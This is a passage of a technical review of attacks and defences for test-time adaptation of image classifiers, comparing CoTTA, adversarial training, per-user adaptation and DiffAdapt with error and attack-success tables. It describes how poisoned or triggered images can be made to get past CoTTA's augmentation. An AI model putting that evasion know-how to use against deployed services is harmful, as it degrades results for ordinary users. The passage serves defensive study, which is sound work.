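In CoTTA, one poisoned update to the student moves the teacher by only a thousandth of the difference between them. Su and colleagues used the same rate when they tested weight averaging as a separate defence. CoTTA also trains the model to give the same answer for cropped or blurred versions of an image, and resets a few random weights to their original values.

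Su and colleagues added these measures to simple entropy minimisation one at a time. The table shows the error on ordinary CIFAR-10-C images under their two attacks.

| Defence | Attack with confident errors | Attack with uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, for comparison | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
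| Filter, augmentation and weight averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random resetting | 20.4% | 20.3% |

With the first three measures, the attacked model had an error of about 20%, almost the same as TENT's 19.7% without an attack, so it kept nearly all of TENT's gain. Augmentation reduced the error more than weight averaging did, although averaging was added last, when there was less error left to correct. Random resetting alone reduced the error to 29.7% and 50.7%, but it gave no further reduction when combined with the other three.

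CoTTA was also the best defence that Nguyen and Nguyen tested. Their attack succeeded about 13% of the time against it, compared with about 3% for the same triggers with no attack. When they blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images before sending them, the success rate rose to about 41%. They had not optimised the attack against CoTTA, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

According to Nguyen and Nguyen, weight averaging removes brittle noise, but malicious images that survive augmentation push the weights in a consistent direction, so their effect accumulates. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate weight averaging. CoTTA's own augmentation may have disrupted the original perturbations. If so, images made to survive cropping and blurring would make the attack effective again simply because they withstand that augmentation.

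In Su and colleagues' results, CoTTA has a larger gain than TENT on every dataset, so its main drawback is the extra computation. It trains all of the model's parameters instead of a small fraction, and processes augmented copies of the inputs.

Removing the trigger worked less well than protecting the adaptation. When Nguyen and Nguyen applied an existing purification method to images with the patch trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 79–93% to 51–66%.

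### Adversarial training

Before deployment, a developer can also include adversarial examples in the original model's training data, so that small changes to an image affect the model less. This defence, called adversarial training, was tested against FCA, the label-free attack on accuracy, using a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

The effect of adversarial training on error without an attack varied by dataset and adaptation method. With TENT, it raised the error from 30.91% to 41.59% on CIFAR-100-C but lowered it from 16.98% to 16.22% on CIFAR-10-C. For a model that only recomputed its statistics, the error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 17.14% to 19.21%.

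The same team tested a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image to prepare a model for unfamiliar data. The table shows TENT's error before and during an FCA attack with changes of up to 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C, no attack → FCA | CIFAR-100-C, no attack → FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.6% → 42.6% |
| AugMix | 14.8% → 23.2% | 28.8% → 35.2% |

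Adversarial training almost stopped the attack on both datasets. But on CIFAR-100-C, the AugMix network was more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one was without an attack. For a service concerned only with overall accuracy, AugMix would therefore have been the better choice there, however often attacks occurred. Adversarial training also protected less well against kinds of changes not used in training. When FCA limited the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each colour value, the error rose to 20.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 45.2% on CIFAR-100-C.

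It is unclear how much of the extra error on CIFAR-100-C is lost adaptation gain, because adversarial training changes the original model, which may have been less accurate before it adapted. Separating the two effects would require measuring each network's error when frozen. It is also uncertain how well the method would work against a triggered attack, since Nguyen and Nguyen used perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the size that this network was trained to resist.

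### Adapting separately for each user

The sample-wise attack requires the attacker's inputs to be in the same batch as the victims'. A service that adapted separately for each user would prevent this, however the attacker computed the perturbations. It would need separate weights as well as separate batches, because in tests by Su and colleagues, batches containing only poisoned inputs did lasting damage. With TENT this would take little storage, since each user would need only their own scale and shift parameters.

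The drawback is that each adaptation has less data. The random error in an average of $m$ independent images shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so statistics from 10 images are about 4.5 times as noisy as statistics from 200. Someone who sends a single photograph gives the service almost no data for adaptation. The service could use the saved statistics until it had enough images, but a new user would then get no benefit from adaptation at first. A camera that sends a steady stream of images would lose much less, and might even benefit, because the service would no longer average its foggy images with another user's sunny ones.

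The argument for separating accounts is based on how the attack works, and Nguyen and Nguyen did not test separation as a defence. They also point out that the attacker and the victim can share an account. For example, an online marketplace might use one account to check photographs from thousands of sellers. If one seller were the attacker, the malicious images would arrive in the marketplace's own batches, and separating accounts would not help.

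A milder measure is to cap the share of a batch that any one account can fill. This keeps the benefit of large batches and makes the median more reliable, but an attacker with enough accounts could still bypass the cap.

### When the poisoned data arrive in advance

For a model adapted offline on poisoned unlabelled data, *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* proposes a defence called DiffAdapt, which gives suspicious examples less weight:

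1. Adapt the model on all the data as usual. The result may contain a backdoor.
2. Add random noise to each image and measure how much the model's prediction changes.
3. Average these changes over all the images that the model assigns to the same class.
4. Go back to the original model and adapt it again, using each class's average as the weight for its images.

If $f$ is the model from the first step, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $J$ is the set of images with the same predicted class as image $i$, the weight is

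$$w_i = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} \big\lVert f(x_j + \epsilon) - f(x_j)\big\rVert$$

The attacker puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, so the trigger and the real content point to the same label. Noise therefore changes the predictions for these images less than for others, and the whole class gets a low weight.

The table shows results on three sets of photographs and drawings. The model adapted with a method called SHOT, and the trigger was a patch of computed noise.

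| Dataset | Frozen accuracy | Adapted on clean data | Adapted on poisoned data, accuracy / ASR | With DiffAdapt, accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 74.5% | 85.7% | 85.0% / 81.6% | 82.7% / 15.4% |
| OfficeHome | 59.0% | 70.4% | 70.7% / 75.8% | 67.8% / 2.6% |
| miniDomainNet | 67.1% | 79.8% | 78.5% / 77.5% | 75.1% / 20.2% |

DiffAdapt lowered accuracy by two to three and a half points compared with undefended adaptation on the same data. Adaptation had gained only 11 to 13 points over the frozen model, and DiffAdapt kept between 63% and 77% of that gain. These models all adapted on poisoned data, so the figures do not show how much accuracy DiffAdapt would lose on clean data.

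The defence was much weaker against a trigger made by blending a cartoon into the image. On OfficeHome, it reduced that attack's success rate only from 80.8% to 69.6%. Pruning reduced it slightly further, to 63.3%, but also lowered accuracy more. The weights may also disadvantage the target class, since its clean images lose influence along with the poisoned ones.

Adapting the model twice also doubles the computation, which may be acceptable for offline work. A live service has to answer each batch straight away, so it cannot first adapt to all the data, look for suspicious examples and start again.

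### Whether the trade-off is forced

Part of the trade-off is unavoidable. If half the images in a batch are foggy and half are clear, and an attacker sent one of the halves, the service cannot tell from the batch alone whether its ordinary users are in fog. Any adaptation rule will respond the same way in both cases, so it will serve ordinary users badly in at least one of them. A more robust average cannot solve this problem, and Nguyen and Nguyen assumed an attacker with half the batch in their main tests. If the attacker has a smaller share, the majority of the batch gives some evidence of the real conditions, which a median can use. Knowing who sent each image would also help, so separate adaptation could work even when batch statistics are not enough.

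The measurements offer some support for a wider trade-off between robustness and accuracy. On ImageNet-C, error rose with each more robust way of normalising, from 66.6% with the mean to 69.6% with MedBN and 85.1% with the median-based scale. But moving from MedBN to the median-based scale reduced the ASR only from 0.4% to 0.3%. Most of the accuracy loss therefore added almost no protection, and looks like a fault of the median-based scale rather than a necessary result of making the model more secure.

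The comparison between adaptation methods is clearer evidence that accuracy and security don't have to be traded against each other. Without an attack, CoTTA and ROID improved accuracy more than TENT on all three datasets, and they also kept more of their gain under attack. This is probably because a model that changes quickly can be harmed by its own errors as well as by an attacker, so limiting how quickly it changes helps in both cases. An operator who now uses TENT could probably improve both accuracy and security by switching to either method, though CoTTA needs more computation.

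Most of the measured loss in clean-data performance therefore seems to come from particular methods. But the evidence for this is mainly from attacks that lower overall accuracy or change one chosen answer, and backdoors with a trigger have so far been harder to stop. The best result against the sample-wise attack is CoTTA's 13% ASR, which tripled after simple changes to the attacker's images. A fairer test would give the attacker 10% or 20% of each batch, let the attack adapt to CoTTA or MedBN, and report accuracy on untriggered images alongside the ASR.
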